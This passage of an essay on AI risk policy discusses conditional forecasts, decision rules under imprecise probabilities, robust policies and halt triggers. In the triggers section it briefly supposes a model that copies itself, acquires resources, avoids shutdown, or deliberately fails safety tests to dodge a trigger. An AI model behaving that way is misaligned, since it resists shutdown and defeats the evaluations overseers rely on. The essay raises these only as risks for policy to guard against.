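Suppose a forecaster puts the existential risk from AI at 5% without regulation and 0.1% with strict regulation. If she is 99% confident that governments will regulate strictly, her overall estimate is about 0.15%. Strict regulation still lowers the risk by 4.9 percentage points, however likely she thinks it is, but a minister who reads 0.15% may conclude that there is no need to regulate. If her forecast persuades governments to do nothing, the risk will be 5% by her own estimate.

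A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the same point about asteroids. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, people would probably try to divert it and might well succeed. The chance that it would destroy civilisation could then be very low, but only because of the attempt, so it would be absurd to use that low chance as a reason to cancel the attempt.

High forecasts can mislead in the opposite direction. Someone who forecasts a 20% risk may think it would be 21% without regulation and 19% with it, because the problem is too hard for any law to solve. Regulation would then lower the risk by two percentage points, less than half the reduction that the 1.08% forecaster expects, so the 1.08% forecaster has the better reason to support it.

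To decide whether to regulate AI, policymakers need estimates of the risk with regulation and the risk without it, which most surveys and contests haven't collected. The MIT AI Risk Initiative came closest with a study in which experts rated risks with and without mitigation. Conditional forecasts can also mislead. If governments regulate strictly only after a terrible accident, strict regulation will occur in the futures where AI has turned out to be dangerous, and a forecaster could truthfully give those futures the higher risk. An organiser should therefore ask what would happen if governments regulated now, for reasons unrelated to new evidence of danger.

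The same reader thinks the problem is worse for AI than for asteroids or the climate. An asteroid will arrive even if people do nothing, and climate scientists can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because people have to build it, and making a system do what its users want is part of making it sell. The reader concludes that probabilities of catastrophe are entirely useless for policy, which goes too far, because one can still compare a world with a particular law to a world without it. But the lack of a baseline is a good reason to distrust any p(doom) given without stated assumptions about what governments and companies will do in the meantime.

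### Deciding with a range

A government might also keep the whole range from 0.12% to 20%. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, and *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, treats it as one way to combine opinions. The range preserves the disagreement that an average hides, but it is difficult to act on.

In the table above, the safety programme is better than doing nothing at both ends of the range, so the government can fund it without deciding who is right. Chappell (2026) defends this kind of conclusion in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, arguing that when the stakes are this high, uncertainty is enough to justify caution and research. He argues that people who dismiss the danger must either be confident that the risk is negligible or think it reasonable to ignore a non-negligible risk, and he considers both positions unreasonable.

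The halt is far better than the safety programme if the risk is 20% and far worse if it is 0.12%, so the range doesn't settle the choice between them. Decision theorists have rules for such cases, but the rules tend to favour one end of the range. One is to limit the damage in the worst case, which here is a 20% risk. That means choosing the halt, even if 99 sceptics disagreed with a single pessimist. A related rule is to minimise regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved. It also favours the halt, because choosing the halt when the risk is 0.12% wastes about $96 trillion, while choosing the safety programme when the risk is 20% forgoes about $564 trillion.

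Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. For example, laboratories that check orders for synthetic DNA make it harder for terrorists to build a virus, whether or not an AI helps them, and a power grid that can withstand a cyberattack is worth having whatever the risk from AI. A government can also justify such measures to somebody who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy.

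One reader of the proposal asked whether the policies should also do enough good if the risk is *high*, and this is its weak point. Someone who puts the risk at 20% before the safety programme and 18% after it will hardly feel that the government has dealt with the problem. Measures that everybody can accept are a sensible place to start, but everybody accepts them partly because they cost and change so little.

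### Triggers and expert assessments

People who disagree about the risk may still agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. A government could decide now to halt development if, say, an independent tester finds that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the probability of such a finding by 2030 at about 1%. On the invented figures, an immediate halt would have a net cost to them of $95 trillion. They could more easily agree to a promise to halt after the finding, because they don't expect to have to keep it and its expected cost to them would be 1% of $58.5 trillion, or about $0.6 trillion.

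They might well regret the concession if the finding came, because it would raise their estimate only to about 1%. At that level the halt would still do more harm than good, so the argument would restart at a very bad time. A trigger settles a dispute only if it would also convince the people who didn't expect it, and the collaboration found few events that would.

Definitions can also make forecasts hard to use in policy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because people can check the results. But they cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance. The question is actually about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it means little for policy. A law triggered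 by such exam results would probably take effect without any new danger. If the trigger were "human-level intelligence" instead, lawyers could argue for years about whether it had been met.

A trigger also depends on somebody keeping a promise to act, and Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause. A law would be harder to drop than a company's policy, though a legislature can repeal one. And the danger might arrive before the warning, especially if a model learned to fail the tests on purpose. Triggers based on incidents are harder to cheat, but they work only after an incident has happened. Noah Smith observes that governments seldom act before a small disaster, which suggests that they will end up with this kind of trigger anyway, so they may as well decide in advance what they will do.

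Officials need more than a probability to decide what to watch for and how to respond. Expert assessments such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, review the evidence on what AI systems can do, how they might cause harm and how well the safeguards work. Officials can check this reasoning and repeat it to the public. A panel like this that tried to agree on a single probability of catastrophe would first have to choose between the arithmetic and the geometric mean of its members' estimates.

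A panel could ask its members only whether the risk is above or below the level at which a policy becomes worthwhile. Someone who can't choose between 5% and 30% can still say that the risk is above 3%, the level above which the halt is better than the safety programme in the invented example. But 3% was also the median estimate of the XPT's AI experts, so a panel of those experts would have split evenly.
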